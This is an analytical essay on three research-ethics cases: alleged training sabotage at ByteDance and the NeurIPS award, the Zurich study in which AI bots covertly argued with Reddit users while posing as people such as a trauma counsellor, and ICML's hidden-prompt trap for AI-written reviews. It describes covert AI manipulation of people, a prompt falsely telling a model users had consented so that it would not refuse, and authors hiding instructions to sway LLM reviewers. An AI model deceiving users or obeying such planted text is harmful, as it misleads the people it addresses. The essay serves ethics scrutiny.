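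According to the statement, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching Goku's training around the clock, while Tian sat in on their meetings and adjusted his code to what they planned to check. On 30 July a colleague noticed altered code on one machine, and the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's directory. If this is accurate, the team spent months looking for bugs, then took two days to find a suspect once it thought of sabotage.

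Tian's claim that he touched only A's jobs is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's description of an attack on a team project. The colleagues' version is more detailed, and 凤凰网科技 found that the online profiles of three named witnesses fit with their having worked at ByteDance. But the witnesses' projects had competed with Tian's for processors, and printed code cannot prove who wrote it. 字母榜 notes that no court has confirmed the colleagues' allegations.

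### The paper and the protest

The winning paper, *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (VAR), describes a program that generates a coarse picture and then predicts it at higher and higher resolutions. Earlier programs of this type generated pictures patch by patch. 虎嗅网 reports that VAR cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 18.65 to 1.73 and made generation about 20 times faster.

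Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* that the committees had judged all accepted papers on scientific merit, "without making separate considerations on authorship or other factors", in keeping with blind review. The committee could hardly have been blind in practice, because VAR had been public under its authors' names since April, but it could choose to ignore the names. The lawsuit was already in the news by the time of the award.

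The anonymous protest, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, conceded that the paper was "technically sound". It accused Tian of sabotaging at least two projects over five months and of hacking into company processors to advance VAR. It urged the research community to reconsider the award and called on ByteDance to retract the paper and work with the NeurIPS organisers to withdraw the prize. It argued that honouring Tian would teach researchers that success matters more than integrity, and cited NeurIPS's mission statement, which promises a conference with "the highest ethical standards".

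### Did the alleged sabotage help the paper?

Withdrawing an award is easy to justify if the winning paper's results turn out to be false, because the committee gave the award for those results. Nobody has shown that VAR's results are false. Its code is public, and ByteDance researchers have since built two further systems on it that leading conferences selected for talks.

The former colleagues do make one accusation of fakery. They say that in 2024 Tian was supposed to be extending VAR to generate images from written descriptions, but that the model he gave colleagues to test was PixArt, which other researchers had already released. They say his software added the word "City" to every request to hide the resemblance, and that testers wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. According to 字母榜, the statement concludes from this that the prize-winning paper is inflated too,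 which doesn't follow, because the accusation concerns a later, internal model. Tian had not responded to the accusation when 凤凰网科技 published its article on 13 October.

Sabotage could also have helped the paper by delaying its rivals, depending on when it happened. ByteDance dates the attacks to June and July, after the paper was public and NeurIPS's May deadline had passed, which is too late to have helped the team get its submitted results. The former colleagues say the attacks began in March with LlamaGen, which belonged to the same family of image generators as VAR. They say that a few weeks before VAR appeared, Tian mixed noise into a file LlamaGen depended on, then rescaled it to look normal. If they are right, Tian may have slowed a competitor when being first mattered. VAR's measurements would still be correct, but the team would not deserve all the credit for being first.

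Tian says that he never lacked processors and that the story of him seizing resources to finish the paper is pure rumour. The anonymous report offered no publicly checkable evidence of a link between the alleged seizure and the paper.

### Does an award honour a paper or a person?

VAR has five authors, and withdrawing the prize would have taken it from all of them. Yi Jiang, the second author, says on his website that he led VAR's development from the first idea to the finished program. Jiang and Zehuan Yuan, the third author, had senior roles in the team whose projects Tian allegedly damaged, so the penalty would have partly punished people hurt by the alleged sabotage. ICML accepts this kind of unfairness when it punishes hidden prompts, because it wants co-authors to check their submissions, but Tian's co-authors could hardly have been expected to check what he did to other projects.

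However, prizes benefit the individuals who win them. After his dismissal Tian lost a job offer from an AI company, and one investment fund that he liked questioned him about ByteDance and then declined to invest. Other investors were more interested. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that his start-up, which had no product or name yet, had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. 虎嗅网 argues that investors cared about the words "NeurIPS best paper" and little else. When the podcast's host asked whether the scandal had made him better known, Tian agreed and compared having both the scandal and the award to a "double buff", a gaming term for two bonuses at once.

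He might have raised the money on talent alone, since investors were paying a lot for people in his field. Still, the prize probably offset much of the harm from his dismissal. Ren Wu also founded a company after Baidu dismissed him in 2015, but he had not won a conference award in between.

Short of withdrawing the award, NeurIPS could have honoured only the other four authors, which would have spared them but required a finding against Tian. Or it could have attached a note saying that a dispute was before the courts, much as the SIGCOMM committee placed a statement on a controversial paper in 2015. That would have required no finding, though many readers would have taken the note for one.

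### Anonymous accusers and an open case

If NeurIPS had withdrawn the award in December 2024, it would have punished Tian while a court was still considering the evidence. He could not have questioned the people behind the report or argued that they were rivals with a grudge. Most of the evidence, such as login records and altered files, belonged to ByteDance, which was suing him, and NeurIPS had no power to demand it.

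Whoever wrote the report had good reason to stay anonymous, though, since they may have worked at ByteDance or hoped to work with people who did. Lauren Oakden-Rayner's experience after criticising GPT-4chan shows what can happen to people who complain under their own names. A conference can protect accusers by learning their identities and not publishing them, but it still has to tell the accused enough about the evidence for them to respond.

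The most important allegation came from ByteDance itself, which had stated publicly that it dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Only the five-month duration, the technical details and the connection with VAR depended on the anonymous report. NeurIPS could have asked ByteDance and Tian about these points and published what it learned, without deciding who was right.

Waiting for certainty also has a downside. Named colleagues did not vouch for the fuller account until 22 months after the award, by which time Tian had used the award to raise money. The appeal may take even longer. Even a final judgment may settle little about the paper, since the lawsuit is about damage to ByteDance.

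ByteDance was better placed to act than NeurIPS because it had the evidence and several of its researchers had co-written the paper. But it had no obvious interest in retracting work it was still building on, and VAR's code remains on its open-source account. The university also had authority over Tian, but he finished his master's degree there in 2025, and there is no public record of what it did about ByteDance's complaint.

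### The keynote and the limits of a conference's authority

NeurIPS did publicly condemn a speaker at the same meeting, the MIT professor Rosalind Picard. In an invited talk, she made a remark about Chinese students that many in the audience found offensive. In *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), the NeurIPS board and organisers said she had "needlessly singled out Chinese scholars", in direct violation of their Code of Conduct. They had told her of their concerns and raised the matter at the conference's public meeting. They promised to explain the code to future speakers and to discuss further changes, but announced no penalty against her.

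NeurIPS rebuked Picard for a remark and honoured Tian, whose employer accused him of wrecking months of colleagues' work. The two decisions look odd together, but the cases differed in what NeurIPS could establish and whom it was responsible for. NeurIPS had invited Picard, and the people she offended were its own attendees. An audience had heard her, so nobody needed login records to establish what she had said, and rebuking her did not harm any co-authors. Tian's alleged offences took place on a company's computers, and only their results, if any, reached the conference.

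NeurIPS could extend its authority by acting on employers' findings. This would help in clear cases, such as when a university finds that a researcher invented data. But it would also let a company damage the career of a former employee it is in a dispute with, simply by reporting them. A safer rule would accept findings only after the accused had a chance to respond to someone independent of the employer. ByteDance's staff notice would not have met that standard in 2024, and the court's first ruling might meet it only for the breach of contract.

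The organisers have broader power over papers, which they can now revoke for ethical breaches. To revoke VAR, the chairs would probably need to show that sabotage contributed to the paper, and for that they would have only the accusers' word against Tian's.

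## The Zurich persuasion experiment on Reddit, 2025

On 26 April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, told its members that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had spent four months arguing with them through chatbots. The bots had posed as real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Three days later the university announced that the researchers would not publish their results. The researchers had disclosed the experiment themselves, whereas NeurIPS had no means of checking the accusations against Keyu Tian. Those who responded to the experiment already had some authority over the forum, Reddit or the university.

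### How the bots worked

Volunteer moderators run each of Reddit's forums and write its rules. On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view shifts awards the commenter a *delta*, so the forum has a public record of which comments changed someone's mind. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software handled each new post in five steps:

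1. It skipped posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked.
2. It assigned the post at random to one of three conditions. "Generic" bots saw only the post. "Personalised" bots also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community-aligned" bots ran on a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
3. In the personalised condition, a second model made those guesses from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
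4. The models wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
5. One of the bot accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the team had falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent". The team probably added this to stop the model from refusing.

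The bot posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. The bot claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of these, and in 46% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group. The moderators' examples of identities the bot claimed include a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital.

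The Zurich bots posted 10 to 15 comments a day, roughly 0.2% of the forum's daily total of about 7,000. Yannic Kilcher's bots had written a tenth of the posts on 4chan's /pol/ board. The Zurich bots crowded out much less human conversation, but they deceived people more personally, since some of them made up a trauma when replying to a stranger's opinion.

### The draft results

The researchers measured the share of comments that earned a delta.

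| Commenters | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised bots | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic bots | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned bots | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

To measure ordinary users' success, the team counted only direct replies to the original post, which must challenge it under the forum's rules. A reply succeeded if it or anything in the discussion below it earned a delta. Beating the average user is a weak test, so the team also ranked the bots against individual users. The personalised bots did better than 98% of experts, whom the team defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

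These figures may overstate the bots' success. The bots had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. They did not say whether they also dropped such posts from the human average. The Decoder's total is 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, which is roughly half the average of the three conditions in the table but still about three times the human rate. The bots' advantage therefore looks real but smaller than in the table.

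It's also unclear what gave the bots the advantage. Each comment was the best of 16 attempts, and few people draft that many replies before posting one. The researchers never tested bots that were barred from inventing a life story, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the lies. Tailoring comments to guesses about users caused much of the anger but made no measurable difference. The gap between personalised and generic bots was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, given about 160 posts in each condition.

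A delta records what someone acknowledged in a discussion, and the researchers did not ask anyone weeks later whether they still agreed. People on r/ChangeMyView have also asked others to argue with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. A single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved answers to a yes-or-no policy question by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when the topic came up moved them by 1 point. The Zurich bots hid that they were machines, but everyone on the forum expects commenters to try to persuade them. The bots' success is therefore weak evidence of how well hidden propaganda works on people who haven't asked for a debate.

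### Advice the researchers could ignore

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the study in April 2024, as part of a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished, and every comment they posted broke the forum's rule on AI.

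They were free to do so. A university spokesperson explained that the committee's opinions are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. An American review board could have forbidden the study if the Common Rule covered it. That rule usually doesn't cover downloading old posts, but bots that argue with living people clearly interact with human subjects.

Even so, the researchers gave the moderators the committee's approval number and wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. Most readers would take this to mean that the team had followed the committee's advice. An advisory committee that gives out approval numbers can make a study more credible without controlling it, and in that respect it may be worse than having no committee.

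The experiment also differed from the one the committee had reviewed. In *META*, its announcement to the forum, the CMV Mod Team (2025) reported that the researchers had planned "values based arguments" and later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee. The researchers cited a provision that let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each.

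A binding veto would probably have stopped the study if the committee had insisted on compliance with the platform's rules, because the moderators say they would have refused permission. It would have been less effective against the invented identities. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the bioethicist Samia Hurst listed what she would have checked before waiving consent: that the risk was no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, that the knowledge was worth it, and that the researchers would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed the low-risk test, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it. A veto works only if researchers must return to the committee whenever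 the design changes.

Hurst added a condition from research in rural communities, that a researcher who wants to study a community needs the consent of whoever is responsible for it. She thought that on Reddit this meant the moderators. The Zurich team argued that an experiment with consent could not show how people behave when they don't suspect persuasion. That is a reason not to warn individual posters, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the experiment secret. The team may well have expected them to refuse.

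After the scandal broke, it became less clear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reported that, according to the university, the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and no Zurich researcher or student was working on it at the time. If so, even a committee with veto power might have had nobody to enforce a veto against.

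### Forty days in private, three in public

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the topic had justified it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise publicly, examine how it had approved the study, do what it could to prevent publication, and in future require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users.

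The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to consult online communities before future experiments. It did not try to stop the paper. The ethics committee had no legal authority to do so, and the university defended publication, telling the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. Nobody outside the university knows how the warning affected the principal investigator, but it probably had little effect if that person was also the lead researcher who had left.

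The researchers refused to withhold the paper or make the apology the moderators wanted, according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025). After 40 days the moderators went public. Two days later, on 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. On 29 April the university told reporters that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. In early May they apologised to the forum and promised not to do this again, according to Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025).

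The moderators had made the same request privately for more than a month, so their arguments alone can't explain the change of mind. The publicity and the legal threat came almost together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Fear may also have played a part. One of the researchers told a Zurich colleague that they were receiving "dozens of death threats". The moderators had tried to limit this kind of abuse by keeping the researchers' names secret and deleting comments that speculated about them. Few critics in the earlier cases took such care. Because the names are secret, hardly anyone can tell whether the researchers have kept their promise.

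Reddit's final account bans came too late to affect the experiment, but earlier ones had reduced the number of accounts it could use. Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team had started with 34 accounts, and that Reddit *shadow-banned* 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The researchers carried on with the other 13. Their draft emphasised that no user had ever voiced a suspicion of AI, but Reddit had caught most of their accounts, perhaps because they looked like spam. It evidently didn't connect them to one experiment, and Lee said that the company had known nothing about the study beforehand.

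### Why conferences had little to do

The draft was an extended abstract, a summary of the kind researchers send to conferences, but no machine learning conference is known to have acted on it. A conference's ethics reviewers could have objected only if the team had submitted the paper, and by then most of the bots' comments would already have been online.

The forum's members had moderators who knew where to complain. Few people harmed by machine learning research are so well organised. The celebrities in Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset, for example, had nobody to speak for them as a group. Reddit also had its own reasons to act, because undisclosed bots threaten the income it earns from users' posts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that advertising beside those posts brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the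 third quarter of 2026, and that Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to license them.

Other academics mostly took the moderators' side. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) called the experiment unethical and asked ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be extra vigilant. It feared that technology companies would use the scandal as an excuse to shut out researchers, as they had after earlier scandals, while continuing to experiment on their own users.

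DuhChappers, one of the moderators, said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first. The Zurich team hadn't asked, and it had manipulated members instead of just observing them.

### What happened to the investigations and the rules

There is no public record of how the university's investigation or Reddit's legal demands ended, or of what exactly Reddit demanded. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users. When Swissinfo spoke to her, she had not opened a formal inquiry and was still working out whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers' retreat may have removed much of the pressure to resolve these matters.

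The ethics committee announced a stricter review process that includes contacting online communities before an experiment. The announcement did not make the committee's opinions binding, so a researcher given the same recommendations could apparently still ignore them, though after 2025 they would know the possible consequences.

Reddit changed more. In May 2025 it said it was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). By late 2026 it was asking only accounts it suspected of being bots to prove that a person was behind them. It was also using AI to find fake accounts and suspicious posts, and was pleased with the results, as Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026) reported.

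These checks target bots in general and would not necessarily stop another experiment like this one. The Zurich accounts were only partly automated, and a researcher who reads and approves every comment can easily prove that a human runs the account, even though the human didn't write the comments. Deception for profit is also still cheap. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of purchased votes can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

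### Should the results have stayed unpublished?

The moderators argued that researchers need a deterrent against intruding on communities, and that losing the paper is a reasonable one. The penalty fits the offence because academic researchers run experiments largely to publish them, and a warning letter still lets them publish. If researchers reliably lose the paper after an ethical breach, even those who care only about their careers have nothing to gain from one. Publishing would also have used forum members' data without their consent a second time.

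The university at first argued that the findings were too important to suppress. This argument has some merit, since refusing to publish doesn't undo the deception, and platforms and governments should know if bots really are several times as persuasive as people. But the moderators doubted that anyone had to experiment on their members to find out. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

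Later research makes the loss look smaller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which people talked to either a human persuader or an AI without being told which. All of them had given informed consent, and the results support the Zurich team's most striking conclusion, that AI can beat skilled human persuaders. Kalla's results favour the Zurich team on one point, because they suggest that artificial experiments misrepresent persuasion in everyday life, but Kalla thinks such experiments exaggerate the danger.

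A better objection is that the penalty, giving up the paper, prevented peer review without stopping the paper's claims from spreading. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and news reports repeated the claim that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as humans. Peer reviewers might have asked about the 583 missing posts. The Atlantic's article called it a shame that probably nobody would ever fully assess the finding.

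The penalty also affected only people who had disclosed their experiment. A propagandist or a company that tests bots in secret has no paper to lose. Some academics might decide to hide their experiments too, but this is unlikely to be common, because anyone who wants to publish has to reveal the experiment eventually.

Communities could also use such a penalty against research that merely embarrasses them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her co-authors retracted after complaints that it had distressed the community it studied. They said they had ethical approval. If every forum could veto every study, nobody could publish research on extremists without their permission. DuhChappers' distinction between manipulating people and observing them seems the right place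 to draw the line, and the Zurich experiment clearly manipulated people.

Other researchers have still learned something from the experiment. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the bots' comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used it for a paper that a workshop on language technology and politics accepted in 2026. But the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check the main comparison. The Zurich team could let the original posters withdraw their data, then give the missing information to independent researchers, who could test that comparison without the team gaining a publication from it.

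## ICML's rejection of 497 papers over AI-written reviews, 2026

In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, regardless of their content, because an author on each had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to. The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions for chatbots in the papers they sent out for review. Conferences had worried about dishonest reviewers for years but had found it very hard to prove misconduct.

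### Reviewers who favour one another's papers

Before a large conference assigns papers, reviewers *bid* by looking through titles and abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review. In a *collusion ring*, authors who are also reviewers tell one another which submissions are theirs, then bid on one another's papers and praise them. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described a ring at an AI conference whose members hid their connections and sometimes bid from duplicate accounts. He wrote that colluders occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

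Littman named neither the conference nor the colluders, because he thought naming them could do more harm than good, and he mentioned no penalty against anyone. He hoped that exposing the practice would lead other researchers to put pressure on colluders, and would help junior researchers get out if senior colleagues had drawn them in. But people can't shun colleagues they can't identify, and Littman doubted that anyone could hold colluders to account without better ways of investigating them.

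Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, tested whether organisers could find rings from the bids. They added invented rings to real bids from a 2021 conference with 526 papers and to artificial bids modelled on NeurIPS 2016, which had 2,446 papers. They then ran algorithms that look for groups whose members bid on one another's papers unusually often.

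The algorithms did badly even against blatant cheating. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the list of actual colluders by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If an algorithm accused ten people and five were guilty, the overlap would be 5/15, or 33%. A conference that acted on these results might therefore accuse about as many innocent people as guilty ones. Honest specialists in a small subfield also bid on one another's papers, which makes them look like colluders.

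Colluders who bid more cautiously escaped every algorithm and still got to review up to 30% of their partners' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Jecmen and colleagues used only the bids and author lists. Real investigators could also check whether a reviewer had bid on papers far from their own field, which might work better.

Organisers can make collusion harder without accusing anyone. In 2021 AAAI, another large AI conference, barred pairs of people from reviewing each other's papers. Three colluders can evade this rule by reviewing in a circle, and such restrictions sometimes keep a paper from its best reviewer. NeurIPS now warns that a false declaration of a conflict of interest can get a paper rejected without review. ICML forbids even tacit arrangements to obtain good reviews.

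### Two rules for reviewers

Organisers control the file that a reviewer uploads to a chatbot, which gives them an advantage against AI-written reviews that they lack against collusion. In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that some senior researchers called such bans unrealistic, while others feared that AI reviewing would destroy authors' trust.

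The organisers asked past reviewers what they wanted, and 74 answered a survey about a complete ban. About 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. With so few answers the margin of error is about 11 points either way, but either rule alone would clearly have annoyed a lot of people. ICML therefore adopted both:

- The *conservative policy* banned LLMs at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
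- The *permissive policy* let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review they had written. They could not ask it for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or a draft.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their paper, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Those who insisted on it had to be willing to follow it themselves if they also reviewed. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), several of whom had organised the conference, report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 16% of reviewers said they preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and 50% would accept either.

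Agarwal and colleagues say they did not put any reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy under the conservative one. Only the 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited late had no choice, and they had to follow the conservative policy. Each reviewer had one policy for all their papers, and the website displayed a reminder on every paper. Anyone the organisers caught would find it hard to claim ignorance, although about 10% of reviewers who answered a July survey said they weren't sure which policy they had followed.

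Many of these people were required to review. With a few exceptions, every submission had to name a qualified author as its reciprocal reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions generally had to serve too. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and did not allow lighter loads. Reviewers who neglected their duties could lose all their own submissions, while the best quarter of reviewers got free registration.

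### The hidden phrases

The organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. Human readers would not normally see it. The organisers then searched the reviews for the phrases, which usually appeared if a reviewer had uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form.

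The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs. The chance of a false match is higher than one in 14.4 billion, though, because a person can use some of the phrases by coincidence. If a human-written review contains eight of them, those eight form 28 pairs, so the chance that one is the pair hidden in that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. At that rate, the chance of any false match across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy is about 0.0001.

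The organisers published that figure on 26 March. It doesn't depend much on my choice of eight phrases, since even fifty in every review would give only about 0.005.

The odds are so low because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Ordinary AI detectors judge writing style, so they can repeatedly flag a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five such detectors and found that they often classed human reviews as machine-written when an LLM had only polished them.

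The figure of 0.0001 accounts only for coincidental matches. A reviewer might also notice the hidden instruction and quote it in a complaint, so a person checked every match. The phrases don't show how much of a review the LLM wrote. They could have appeared in a careful review written by a person who then had a chatbot improve the English, with the PDF in the same conversation. That still broke the conservative policy, and the organisers stressed that they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

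### What the reviewers lost

The organisers announced the results on 18 March. They had found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers and deleted those reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 submissions that depended on them, about 2% of the total. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions that year, so about 130 of the 497 would probably have got in. By comparison, NeurIPS had rejected five main-track papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 together.

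The other 108 reviewers had no active submission that relied on their reviewing, so they lost no papers for the same offence. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Most of the other offenders had used AI for only some of their reviews, or had edited the phrases out of the rest.

The penalty created work for people who had broken no rule. Area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews, and the organisers expected some of the punished reviewers to stop responding. Some of the rejected submissions already had a full set of reviews. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* is by an area chair whose batch included one of the rejected papers.

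### Innocent co-authors

If the 497 papers had five authors each, about 2,000 places on their author lists belonged to people other than the reviewer who broke the rule. ICML usually argues that collective penalties will make group leaders check their colleagues' work more carefully. That argument makes much more sense for submissions, which every author can read, than for reviews, because ICML forbids reviewers to share the papers they are reviewing without permission. A co-author could pick a reliable colleague as the reciprocal reviewer and remind them of the policy, but could not properly supervise them. ICML does encourage first-time reviewers to find an experienced mentor, who may oversee their reviewing.

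A better argument is that authors owe reviews in exchange for the ones they receive, and they haven't met that obligation if their reciprocal reviewer has a chatbot do the work. But by this reasoning the organisers could have let the co-authors offer a substitute. They could also have barred the offender from submitting for a year or two, as some reviewers later suggested. Co-authors would then know in advance whom to leave off a paper, although a student who depends on a barred supervisor would still suffer.

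Researchers whose papers were rejected could submit them elsewhere within months, which made the penalty milder. But a student who needed a publication to finish a degree or apply for a job that summer may still have lost a lot.

### Only careless users were caught

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers found that most LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. They admitted that the method was easy to evade, and that reviewers could have read about it during almost the whole review period. A reviewer could evade it by finding the hidden text, rewriting the LLM's answer, or typing questions about the paper instead of uploading it.

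After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs completed an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, who also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The last row below covers reviewers who had accepted either policy and whom the organisers then assigned to one at random.

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews tested for the phrases | About 53,000 | About 34,000 |
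| Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking their policy | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% |

About 11,300 reviewers were under the conservative policy. If 22.5% of those who escaped detection also used an LLM, about 2,400 offenders went undetected and the organisers caught roughly one in six. The share caught may be lower, since people who broke the rule had a reason to ignore the survey. But many who admitted using an LLM may only have polished their English. The hidden phrases mostly caught people who pasted in a chatbot's answer, and they are probably the right ones to catch if a conference can catch only one in six.

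Reviewers who admitted questionable uses of LLMs often blamed their workload or said they had not known which uses were allowed. Marie Soulière, who oversees editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, told Nature that researchers need clear guidance, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Clearer guidance would help reviewers under the permissive policy more than those who had agreed not to use LLMs at all.

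### No penalty under the permissive policy

The organisers found the phrases almost twice as often in reviews under the permissive policy, in about 990 of them, but punished nobody. These reviewers could upload the paper and have an LLM polish their text, so the phrases might have appeared through permitted use. But 16% of the reviewers who answered the survey admitted that an LLM had drafted an outline or part of their review, which the permissive policy forbade.

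Chance also affected who was punished, because the organisers used a lottery to assign a policy to 1,920 of the reviewers who would accept either one. If two of them had pasted in the same kind of AI review, only the one assigned the conservative policy would have lost a paper. The organisers say they were punishing that reviewer for breaking a promise not to use an LLM at all. This distinction is fair, particularly to authors who had insisted on a review without AI, but it gives reviewers a reason to choose the permissive policy next time, whether or not they plan to use an LLM.

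Area chairs, who have more influence over a paper's fate than any single reviewer, had no specific guidance on LLMs. Nearly half of those who answered the survey had used one.

### Did the AI reviews do any harm?

Kim and colleagues used the random assignments to compare the two policies. Papers that the organisers moved at random to the conservative policy had a 27.0% chance of acceptance, compared with 26.5% for the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. This suggests that the choice of policy made little difference to authors, which makes the 497 rejections look severe.

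But the experiment compared policies, and many reviewers under both used AI. Pangram's figures for AI use in the random groups differ by only about 13 percentage points, so if using AI changed a reviewer's score by one point, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.13. The measured difference within the same papers was 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Dividing that margin by 0.13 gives about half a point, so AI use could have changed a reviewer's score by up to about half a point, which could decide a borderline paper, without the experiment detecting it.

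### Authors who hide instructions too

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites reports that scientists, like the organisers, had hidden instructions in papers, in their case to get positive reviews. ICML authors can lose all their submissions for this kind of prompt injection. The hidden instruction works only if the reviewer gives the paper to an LLM, so under the conservative policy it could succeed only if both author and reviewer had broken the rules.

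The organisers' tests suggest that such tricks could work, since most models obeyed the instruction to include two phrases. They may be less likely to obey an instruction to praise a paper. A few reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had used LLMs to look for planted instructions, which the conservative policy would have prohibited.

The two kinds of hidden text are also easy to confuse. NeurIPS hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, and a reviewer who noticed one could easily have blamed the authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers told each reviewer who wrote to them about the text not to penalise the paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own submission.

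### Reactions, and what other conferences did

Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of Nature's report, says that some researchers supported ICML and wanted other conferences to follow. One critic told Nature that the penalty would "only demotivate all the reviewers". When NeurIPS used hidden instructions, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Atito thought organisers blamed reviewers too much because reviewers were the most visible part of a system with bigger problems.

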